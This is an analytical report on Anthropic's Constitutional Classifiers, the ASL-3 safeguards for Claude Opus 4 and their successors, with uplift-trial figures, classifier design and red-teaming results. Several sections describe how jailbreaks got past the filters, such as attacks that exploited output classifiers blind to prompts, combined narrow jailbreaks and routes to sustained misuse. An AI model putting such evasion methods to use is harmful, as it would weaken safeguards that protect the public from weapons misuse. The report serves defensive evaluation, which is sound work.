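# Anthropic's use of Constitutional Classifiers in the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4

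## What had Anthropic promised, and what did it switch on in May 2025?

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that the AI company Anthropic runs around some of its Claude language models. Each filter is itself a language model that checks what users send and what Claude writes back, and blocks a narrow class of dangerous material. Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team developed the method, and on 22 May 2025 the company made it central to the protections for a new flagship model, Claude Opus 4. No earlier Claude model had run under these protections, which are called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They are meant to stop people from using the model to make weapons of mass destruction, especially biological ones, and to prevent theft of the model itself.

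In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The launch of Opus 4 was the first real test of that commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release, governed the launch. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, which reached Version 3.4 in July 2026.

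### How the policy works

Under the RSP, a Capability Threshold is a level of dangerous ability, named in advance, at which the existing protections are no longer enough. The Required Safeguards are the protections a model must have once it reaches that threshold. They come in numbered levels, each with a Deployment Standard, which covers misuse by people who have access to the model, and a Security Standard, which covers theft of the model weights. The weights are the numerical parameters that make up the model, and anyone who had them could run it without filters. Some thresholds trigger only one of the two standards. For example, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher would need the ASL-3 Security Standard but not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard.

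The policy puts the burden of proof on Anthropic. When a model is notably more capable than the last one that Anthropic fully assessed, the company must run a comprehensive assessment. Its testers must use versions without safety training, because a real attacker might jailbreak or steal the model, and they must allow for the extra performance that a realistic attacker could get from it. If the results show that the model is far enough below every threshold, the baseline level, ASL-2, remains in place. If Anthropic cannot show this, it must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, Anthropic anticipates a long period in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

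The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, then share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on the policy. No regulator takes part. Perrigo reported in TIME on launch day (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*) that the company judges its own compliance and that a breach carries no outside penalty beyond possible damage to its reputation.

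The relevant threshold for Opus 4 was CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic science background, such as an undergraduate degree, to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. Its help is compared with what the same people could do using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise at the start. The next threshold, CBRN-4, concerns help for state programmes that already employ experts. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and it keeps a confidential list of worrying capabilities. The policy's wording is also inconsistent, since the summary table uses *and* between creating or obtaining weapons and deploying them, while the detailed definition uses *or*.

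### From ASL-2 to ASL-3

Every Claude model before Opus 4 ran under ASL-2. Its deployment safeguards included a usage policy that forbids catastrophic uses, published model cards, training to refuse harmful requests, some automated detection of misuse, checks on customers' fine-tuning, and channels for users to report dangerous outputs. Perrigo noted that earlier Claude models already had systems similar to the classifiers switched on in May 2025, which Anthropic said it had improved to catch people trying to build a bioweapon.

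ASL-2 is meant to make misuse less common. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard goes further and requires safeguards that are robust to persistent attempts at misuse, a phrase that left Anthropic considerable room for interpretation. To meet the standard, the company has to satisfy seven criteria. The right-hand column below lists the measures that *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's public account of the switch to ASL-3, matches to each criterion.

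| Criterion | What Anthropic has to show | What it pointed to in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modeling | It has mapped the ways in which someone could cause a catastrophe with the deployed model, and will revise the map | Work with outside experts |
| Defense in depth | Several layers protect the model, each designed to catch what earlier ones miss | Real-time classifiers, slower offline monitoring, a bug bounty (cash for outsiders who report jailbreaks), threat intelligence |
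| Red-teaming | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to extract, consistently, information that greatly adds to what other tools offer them | Attack exercises during research and before launch, the bug bounty |
| Rapid remediation | It will find and fix successful attacks before they meaningfully help anyone cause a catastrophe | Techniques for quickly retraining the classifiers |
| Monitoring | It has said beforehand what evidence would show that risk is within the accepted range, and reviews performance regularly | Offline monitoring, the bug bounty, threat intelligence |
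| Trusted users | It has rules for who may use a less restricted version, and other controls that give equal assurance | Vetting of organisations, with targeted exemptions |
| Third-party environments | The other criteria also hold where a partner company hosts the model | The same classifiers and access rules across platforms |

The policy's red-teaming criterion does not specify how many hours or how much access the attackers should get, or what result would count as failure. The stated reason is that the right standard depends on how well monitoring and repair work.

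Anthropic activated the Security Standard at the same time. It requires strong protection of the weights against criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and most other attackers, but not against state programmes that target the company specifically. Anthropic reported more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights and a rule that a second person must approve any access to the weights.

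### Why universal jailbreaks

A model with refusal training normally declines to help with a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets it to answer anyway. Some jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next, while a universal jailbreak works on most questions in a domain. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic was most concerned about "highly effective" universal jailbreaks, which also leave the model's abilities largely intact. A jailbreak that makes the model's answers vague or wrong gives an attacker little uplift, meaning extra ability to do harm beyond what other tools provide.

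Anthropic focused on this kind of attack because of how it expected a novice to use the model. It consulted specialists at the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and drew on an expert workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It concluded that making these weapons takes many steps that require knowledge and skill, often go wrong and include one or more bottlenecks. A non-expert would need substantial guidance throughout, with dozens of queries over weeks, if not months. A trick that works once is of little use to them because they need a method that keeps working as new problems come up. A defense that makes such methods rare and short-lived therefore removes most of the help, even if the model still gives away single answers.

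The argument is good if its assumptions are right, and Anthropic acknowledged its weak point, which is that a novice might get a useful plan from a short exchange and then carry it out over months without the model. The company was not confident about how likely this was. It judged sustained advice far more valuable to an attacker and provisionally left short interactions out of its main analysis, but said the safeguards should reduce the risk from them too.

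Anthropic said at launch that the new measures were not meant to address harms unrelated to CBRN weapons, defend against jailbreaks that are not universal, or stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of a known nerve agent. According to a footnote in Anthropic's account of the activation, the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold covers four kinds of weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that some bioweapons might kill people without causing a pandemic, and that the company was not trying to block every such misuse but to "narrowly target the most pernicious".

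A few months later, Anthropic explained why it had put biology first in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). A virus can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have lowered material barriers that used to act as a passive defense.

### The decision on Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Claude Opus 4, under ASL-2 in February 2025, but its testers had seen better performance in every risk domain and some uplift in trials with human participants. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, published with the model, said there was "a substantial probability" that Anthropic's next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, and that the company was speeding up work on targeted classifiers. A month later, *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) described "early warning" signs, with models approaching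 or exceeding expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology but still falling short of Anthropic's thresholds for national security risk.

After the Sonnet 3.7 launch, Anthropic decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not testing proved them necessary. The company said it wanted the protections ready before it might need them, and wanted to start early on the refinements it expected to make in use. The test results for Opus 4 settled whether the company could justify releasing the model without ASL-3, but they did not prompt the work on those protections.

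The most closely watched of those results came from a controlled trial, which Anthropic describes in the joint system card for Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25% (±13 points), compared with 63% (±13) for participants with Opus 4 and 42% (±11) for those with Sonnet 4. The uplift over the control group was 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4.

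Anthropic had calculated beforehand that an uplift of five times or more would create significant additional risk and that anything up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable. Opus 4 fell within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered the result too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. The arithmetic supports that caution. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, well within the reported spread, the same Opus 4 score would have given an uplift of almost 2.9 times. Grading can also change the result. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, gave an uplift of about 2.1 times for Sonnet 3.7 at its release; under Deloitte's updated rubric, the figure fell to 1.53.

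Other tests pointed the same way without settling the matter:

- Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days probing the models and noted substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of the path to a weapon. Both new models still made critical errors that would have defeated many attackers.
- In two long virology exercises that software agents carried out, a score below 50% would have ruled the danger out and a score above 80% would have counted as crossing the ASL-3 line. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other.
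- A virology quiz was no help in drawing the line, since even Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the human experts' average.

The last problem affects other AI developers too. Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk had quickly become too easy for the models. Assessments therefore depend heavily on trials with people, which few companies had run. Of the seven AI developers compared in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), only Anthropic had run one.

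It is unclear how much a written plan reveals about real danger. Every participant in the trial made at least one critical failure, and Anthropic considers text-based trials a weak proxy for carrying out a plan, which also takes materials, persistence and hands-on skill. Its one early laboratory experiment, a 2024 pilot with eight people and basic protocols, found no uplift from Claude. Anthropic was not very reassured, because the participants with only the internet also did surprisingly well, which suggested that practical skill may be less of a barrier than many experts suppose. The planning trial also does not fully match the threat model, because it measured what people could plan with two days of access, while the safeguards are mainly designed for an attacker who comes back for weeks or months.

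Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2. It had improved on Sonnet 3.7, but by much less than Opus 4 had, and Deloitte's red-teamers found it similar to the older model. However, Anthropic acknowledged that the uplift trial had used an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet 4. The model also scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology exercises, in the middle range that called for further evaluation. Anthropic planned more tests but did not expect them to change its decision.

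Anthropic described the May 2025 activation of ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 as precautionary and provisional. It did not claim that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, and said it might return the model to ASL-2 if further testing allowed. Kaplan told TIME that the company's modelling suggested a user might be able to try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, which is a stronger statement than anything in the published trial results. But he explained the decision as the system card did, saying that the model came "close enough that we can't rule it out", without claiming that Anthropic knew it was dangerous.

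## How did a research prototype become a production filter?

Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team published the method behind the Opus 4 filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) in January 2025, four months before the launch. The team wanted to stop universal jailbreaks without making the model much more expensive or turning away legitimate users. In early experiments, they trained the model itself to resist attacks that had already worked, but the resistance did not transfer reliably, for example from ordinary text to code. A separate filter requires no change to the model, and developers can adapt it to a new danger by rewriting its rules.

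### From written rules to training data

The work starts with the classifier constitution, a plain-English list of content to block and content to allow. The team published an example for chemical weapons. The harmful list covers acquiring, making and deploying the most tightly controlled agents, while the harmless list covers school chemistry, common medicines and cooking. The harmless list also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this filter targets only chemical weapons and the model's own refusal training has to deal with the rest.

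Examples based on the harmless list improved robustness by more than 40% in one test. A classifier that confuses safe chemistry with dangerous chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid blocking ordinary users, but that threshold also lets more attacks through.

The rules then become training data in several steps:

1. A helpful-only model, which has no refusal training, writes queries for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
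2. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and combining them with known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier sees the same content in many forms.
3. In automated red-teaming, a language model reads descriptions of known attacks and invents new ones. Low-quality examples can do harm here. The team left this step out of one later version because the supposedly benign examples were too close to the prohibited content.
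4. The team adds a pool of harmless conversations, which it collected from contractors and not from Claude's users.

### How the two classifiers work

The input classifier is a language model that takes the whole prompt, placed in a template, and labels it harmful or harmless by predicting the words that come next. It also learns to block prompts designed to get harmful text past the output classifier.

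The output classifier has a harder task because Claude's answers appear on screen while the model is still writing them. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer there. Sharma and colleagues trained it to minimise this loss function:

$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

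Here $t_{1:T}$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, and $y$ is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The term $p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})$ is the classifier's estimate, from the first $T'$ tokens, of the probability that the full answer is harmful. Binary cross-entropy ($\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$) is a penalty that is small when the estimate is close to the truth and grows steeply when the classifier is confidently wrong. Because the sum includes a penalty at every token, training pushes the classifier to recognise a harmful answer as early as possible. The first term is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, and its weight, $\lambda$, sets how strongly training preserves the classifier's original language ability.

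The team could calculate the estimate from either the current token's score or the running maximum, which is the highest score so far. The running maximum matches real use, where a single high score ends the answer for good, but it can make training unstable because only one token provides a training signal. Using the current score keeps training stable. The team therefore began with the current score and shifted gradually to the running maximum over the first three quarters of training.

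A filter that checks an answer token by token could stop it too late. The team tested this by cutting answers off where the classifier would have intervened, and found that harmful information had already appeared in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts. Output classifiers were also more accurate when they worked like the input classifier, but the team chose the token-by-token design because it made streaming simpler.

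### A strict prototype and a cheaper version

The version that outsiders attacked was too strict for real use. Its classifiers, built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and guarding the same model, refused about 44% of traffic from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic invited 405 people through the bug-bounty company HackerOne to attack this version, and about 183 became active. They had to get the model to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons and could earn up to $15,000 per report. A language model graded the answers, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as much as a helpful-only model's typical response.

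None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at half detail. At full detail, the best report answered five, and the best participant answered six across all of their reports. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

The team's central estimate of the effort was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why the paper's summary gives "over 3,000" hours. The estimate relies partly on participants' own reports, which may inflate it. Participants had some help that a real novice would lack, since they learned which answers had passed and could resubmit. But an answer with half the detail was enough to earn the money, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks.

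Sharma and colleagues also roughly estimated what this would mean for real-world uplift. They imagined a project with 50 steps that must all succeed, and gave each step a 95% chance of success with full answers and 50% with half the detail. They used the best participant's record to set how often an attacker would get each kind of answer. On these assumptions, the classifiers cut the chance of finishing the project by about five orders of magnitude. That result depends heavily on allowing only one attempt per step. If an attacker could retry each failed step once at the same odds, the reduction would be only about thirteenfold. The team offered the model as an illustration and acknowledged that real novices could recover from some errors.

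The paper's overhead figures come from a different system, which the team tested only with automated attacks. That system used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku for both classifiers, guarded an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and covered only chemical weapons. The test set contained 5,681 jailbreak attempts using techniques the team had kept out of the training data. With the classifiers, the model refused over 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% without them.

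On 5,000 real Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The team estimated from Anthropic's prices per token that computation rose by 23.7%. Almost all of this increase came from reading prompts a second time, since prompts averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers only about 600.

People who work with chemistry would have noticed the filter more. It wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but only 1.5% of those in MMLU, an easier test. On chemistry questions from real chatbot users, it blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% the model refused on its own.

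The paper therefore did not show that a single system could both withstand determined attackers and be practical to run. The closest system was a Haiku version trained to cover the prototype's wider range of weapons, which wrongly refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. It did better than the prototype on a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, but the red-teamers had not designed those prompts to defeat it.

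### What changed for Opus 4

For the launch, Anthropic used smaller classifiers than the ones outsiders had attacked and set a lower target for false positives. Both changes can weaken a filter. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers catch more attacks at the same false-positive rate, and the simplest way to reduce false positives, raising the threshold, lets more attacks through. Anthropic acknowledged in its Deployment Safeguards Report that there was "no guarantee" the deployed system would be as robust as the earlier ones, and that some questions are much easier to jailbreak than others. In the prototype trial, over 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so the result might not hold for the questions a real attacker needs answered. The January figures describe other systems, but Anthropic tested the launch version separately, and better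 training data may have made up for some of the lost size.

The constitution changed too. Anthropic's report on the activation describes three kinds of content: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that could be legitimate but are also relevant to the threat. The company trained the classifiers on synthetic examples of all three. It did not publish the rules for biology or explain how the filter treats ambiguous cases.

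Some organisations have legitimate work that the filter would block. Anthropic manually checks that these organisations are genuine, have basic security and have followed its usage policy. It can then exempt them from certain classifier actions but keeps monitoring them, and can turn the filters back on if it suspects misuse.

The link between the research and the production filter is also weaker because the filter was initially restricted to biological weapons, while the automated tests in January and a later public challenge both concerned chemical weapons. Readers of the launch announcement could easily miss this restriction. Anthropic wrote in the main text that the classifiers would block "a narrow class of harmful CBRN information", and explained only in a footnote that it started with biology because it believed biology to "account for the vast majority of the risk".

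Little is public about how the research became a product. According to the credits in the January paper, the engineers Raj Agarwal, Rob Gilson and Alex Silverstein implemented the streaming classifiers for red-teaming. All three also worked on the infrastructure of the 2026 successor. Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research Team until resigning in February 2026, listed "actually putting those defences into production" among personal successes in a farewell letter quoted by Gizmodo. This suggests that the researchers stayed involved through deployment. But Anthropic did not say in its launch documents who took over the filters or when, which models the classifiers were built from, or what thresholds they used. It called the added computing cost "moderate" and said it had reduced false positives significantly, but gave no number for either.

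### Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave figures comparing a "last-generation" system with three newer ones. The older system paired an input classifier built from Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller output classifier. It resembles the Opus 4 launch filter, but the paper does not say they are the same, and the older system covered all four kinds of CBRN weapons.

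Paid red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the last-generation system. The paper defines these as attacks that get answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Four of the attacks got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Red-teamers had thus found universal jailbreaks, by the half-detail standard, for a system efficient enough for production. The strict prototype had withstood such attacks by that standard, although its test used different questions and rewards.

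Part of the problem was that the output classifier judged answers without seeing the prompts. The attacks that exploited this also damaged the model's performance, lowering Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The team worried that attackers could find methods that did less damage.

The first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the prompt. It was more robust but used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers. To reduce this, the team built a two-stage cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens everything and a better one checks only what the first flags. The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while writing.

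| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues changed the loss function used to train the probe. The 2025 version penalises a classifier for rating the opening of a harmful answer as harmless, even if the harmful content only comes later. The new version averages the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens and weights the penalty at each token in proportion to $\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)$, where $\bar{z}_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ is a constant. Tokens that the probe rates as safe then add very little to the loss, so the probe can give low scores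 until harmful content appears. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation still incurs a large penalty.

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and a weighted average of the two scores decides the outcome. Anthropic tried the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, which normally means recording a filter's decisions without enforcing them. It flagged 0.05% of queries. In its summary, Anthropic called this an 87% drop from the original classifiers, based on the 0.38% rate in the 2025 research paper. The drop from the last-generation system's 0.073% is about a third. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a lower rate of 0.036% because its "production-grade" system is the two-stage cascade without the probe.

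The 3.5% figure for computation is a share of what the last-generation classifiers used, not of what Claude uses. Anthropic put the overhead at roughly 1% of computation on Opus 4 traffic. Together, the two figures imply that the older classifiers added about a quarter to a third, which fits the 23.7% estimated in the original research.

The reduction in compute is much better established than the gain in robustness. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, but few vulnerabilities were found in either system. If the final system had been as vulnerable per query as the last-generation one, a result this good would still have come up by chance about one time in seven. Bounty programmes can also miss jailbreaks. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though they needed a lot of effort and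 automated tools.

### Retraining the biology filter for Fable 5

In 2026 Anthropic again chose to accept a high rate of false positives. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's tests had shown that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift, a firmer finding than the one for Opus 4. Requests that trigger the filter go to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months.

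Anthropic narrowed the filter with the same method it had used in 2025. Over several weeks it rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests diverted to Opus 5 fell by about 85%. The change mostly benefited students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions.

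This time Anthropic said how it treats ambiguous content. Fable 5 still handed over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic promised researchers a separate route through trusted access. It said it had verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but did not publish how many the classifier misses.

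## Why did Anthropic say its layers of defense were enough?

Anthropic expected its classifiers to miss some attacks, so its case for releasing Opus 4 did not depend on them alone. In its Deployment Safeguards Report, Anthropic argued that jailbreaks good enough to help someone build a weapon would be hard to find. It also expected to learn of any such jailbreak soon after someone found it, and to block it quickly. An attacker who needed help for weeks or months would then rarely have a working jailbreak for long enough.

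### What Anthropic took "robust" to mean

The RSP sets no numerical target for how robust the safeguards must be. Anthropic said it could not supply one because nobody has real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons from which to calculate the risk. It instead interpreted the requirement qualitatively, to mean that it had to identify the most likely ways AI could help individuals acquire and deploy CBRN weapons and put significant obstacles in their way.

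Anthropic justified this reading by pointing out that when it made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. The company understood its commitment as a promise to end that situation.

Anthropic considered two stricter readings of the standard and rejected both. One would require protection against every path to harm, including unlikely ones that are much harder to block. The other would require safeguards that work 100% of the time against the paths it had identified. Anthropic argued that the RSP does not set such a strict standard, and that the policy's rules on monitoring and rapid repair are based on the expectation that defenses will sometimes fail. The policy also calls for "proportional" and "iterative" governance. Anthropic believed that the burdens of extreme restrictions would outweigh their benefits and that such restrictions could draw effort away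 from other ways of reducing risk.

The report does not say how large an obstacle has to be to count as "significant". Few people would insist on perfect safeguards, but "significant obstacles" could fall far short of them. The RSP's red-teaming criterion sounds more demanding, since it asks for evidence that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to extract dangerous information consistently. Safeguards could make universal jailbreaks much harder to find than they used to be and still not meet that criterion.

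### Layers that block and layers that repair

Three of the measures can keep a dangerous answer from reaching a user. Refusal training, which earlier models also had, teaches Opus 4 to refuse people who simply ask for one. Anthropic acknowledged that well-known jailbreaks get around this training in most AI models. The real-time classifiers are meant to catch the prompts and answers that get past it. Vetting limits who can use Claude without some of that filtering.

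The remaining measures help only after an attack has worked, or after someone has found one that would:

- **Offline monitoring** uses more powerful classifiers to look for harmful conversations. They can take more time and computing power than the real-time filter, but Anthropic noted that they cannot intervene right away. They show how often attacks get through and how often the filter blocks harmless users.
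- **The bug bounty** pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality and breadth. At the top rate, a skilled person who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour.
- **Threat intelligence** firms search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. They also look for leaked API keys, the credentials that let software use Claude, especially keys belonging to exempt organisations.
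- **Rapid response** is the repair work itself. Anthropic said it could often adjust the classifiers in one to ten days, while an attack that exposed a deeper flaw might take weeks or months to fix.

These four measures shorten the time an attacker's method works, but they can't take back an answer the attacker has already received. This makes them much more valuable against an attacker who needs help over weeks than against one who needs only one good session. They also depend on people outside the company. A bounty works only if the people who find jailbreaks would rather report them than sell them, and Anthropic planned to watch for black-market prices higher than its bounties.

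### How hard were the filters to beat?

Anthropic's largest body of evidence came from a public challenge in February 2025. The target was a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automated grader scored each answer against a list of expected details.

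Anthropic reported that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and that only four of them, or 1.2%, answered all eight. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and averaged 50. After answering seven questions, they still needed at least three more hours to answer the last one. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader, which a real attacker would not have.

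HackerOne says there were 339 participants in total, so it is unclear how many people failed at the first question. It also says that one of the four winning entries used a universal jailbreak, one used a "borderline-universal" jailbreak, and two combined several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic presented the 50-hour average as the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, but only one of the four entries clearly used one. The difference may matter little to an attacker, who could also use several narrow jailbreaks if together they got every question answered.

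Fifty hours is also a small part of a project that lasts months. The result is more reassuring about the skill a jailbreak requires than about the time it takes, because very few of the people who tried succeeded. But someone without training in biology could still be good at jailbreaks, or could work with someone who is.

The challenge did not test the production filter, so Anthropic ran automated tests on the version it planned to release. In one test, it disguised 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreak techniques to make about 10,000 examples. It left out disguises so complex that even a helpful-only model could not answer them. The system blocked the prompt or the answer in 99.7% of cases, so roughly 30 got through.

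Another test used attacks from an earlier bug bounty, chosen because they had drawn out at least half the detail a helpful-only model would give. The older classifiers blocked 93.1% of these attacks and the release candidate blocked 98.3%, which cut the share missed by about three quarters. This is good evidence that the smaller production classifiers were no worse than the older ones at blocking known attacks. It is weaker evidence about new attacks, since none of these attackers had been able to study the release candidate and adapt to it.

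Anthropic also checked whether the filter covered enough of biology. The filter blocked 64.6% of items from WMDP, a public question set used as a proxy for knowledge about weapons, and 72.3% from the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic had not aimed for 100% on either, because both leave out clearly dangerous material. The filter blocked every prompt from Anthropic's own trial of attack planning.

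People attacked the new classifiers before launch. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in an updated system, not yet deployed publicly, that guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. This bounty and other red-teaming found several methods that could extract relevant information. Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all of them. This was the most relevant human test, but Anthropic published the fewest numbers about it, leaving out how many people took part, how long they worked and how many questions they answered.

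### Do jailbreaks spoil the answers?

Anthropic relied heavily on the idea that a successful jailbreak makes Claude less useful. It compared jailbroken answers that passed in the public challenge with answers from a helpful-only model, and said the helpful-only model's answers scored "consistently much higher". They did score higher on seven of the eight questions, where the jailbroken answers earned between 59% and 75% as many points. On the second question, the jailbroken answers scored higher, with 4.8 points to the helpful-only model's 4.4.

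Part of the reason for the reversal is that the jailbreak average includes only answers that reached the pass mark of 4, while the helpful-only average includes weak answers too. Anthropic acknowledged a problem with the other seven comparisons, which is that participants moved on as soon as they passed. On six questions, their average was no more than 0.2 points above the pass mark. The scores mostly reflect where participants stopped, so they can't show how good the answers could have become with more effort.

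Anthropic tested the idea more directly in a small uplift trial. It recruited 24 people with a science or technical background but no experience in biology, and gave them up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search. Another eight also had a model without safeguards. The last eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that automatically applied a jailbreak developed by an expert. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

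The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the internet-only group, with no statistically significant difference. Since the model did answer virology questions under the jailbreak, Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had badly damaged the quality of the answers.

With eight people per group, however, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 points out of 100, for example, the two groups would have to differ by about 14 points to reach statistical significance. The Opus 4 trial found a gap of 38 points between the model and internet groups, so a benefit slightly more than a third as large could have gone unnoticed.

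Technical problems complicate the comparison further. The jailbreak group had trouble reaching the model and the tool at first, so Anthropic gave it three days when the others had two. The lack of uplift is more convincing if the extra day more than made up for the lost time; otherwise, these problems may partly explain the group's poor result. The trial also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that others would do the same damage.

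### How quickly could Anthropic repair a hole?

Anthropic relied on a technique called jailbreak proliferation to repair its classifiers, in which a language model writes many variations on a reported attack and the company retrains the classifier to recognise them. To test the technique, researchers divided about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming that Sharma and colleagues had described into an earlier and a later half. They retrained the classifier on variations of the earlier prompts and tested it on the later ones. Retraining reduced the attacks' success rate from 11% to 0.53%.

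Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but Anthropic said putting it into production could take days. The repair also made the classifier more likely to flag legitimate users' questions by mistake, with false positives on GPQA's biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could reduce these errors with more harmless training examples.

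Splitting the prompts by date makes this a fairer test than splitting them randomly, because the classifier was tested on attacks that came after the ones it was trained on. But the later prompts came from the same programme, and participants may well have kept using similar methods. Anthropic found that retraining helped less against attacks unlike those in the training data. The company also can't respond to a jailbreak until it learns of it, so an attacker who keeps one private can go on using it.

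### Seven ways to get sustained help

Anthropic then asked how someone might still get help for long enough to matter. It listed seven routes and gave the most attention to publicly known jailbreaks, because they would require the least skill.

| Route | Why Anthropic thought the risk was low |
|---|---|
| Use a highly effective jailbreak that is public | Such jailbreaks would be rare, and the company would notice and fix them |
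| Find a private one | The attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters and other red-teamers did |
| Buy or borrow a private one | The seller would have to keep it from Anthropic, and the buyer would risk detection |
| Abuse a trusted user's exemption | Anthropic vets these users, monitors them and looks for leaked keys |
| Steal the model weights | The ASL-3 security controls stop most attackers |
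| Use a stolen model that someone else has released | The thief would have to spread it without Anthropic finding out and shutting it down |
| Ask harmless-looking questions that add up to real help | Anthropic designed the classifiers to block this too |

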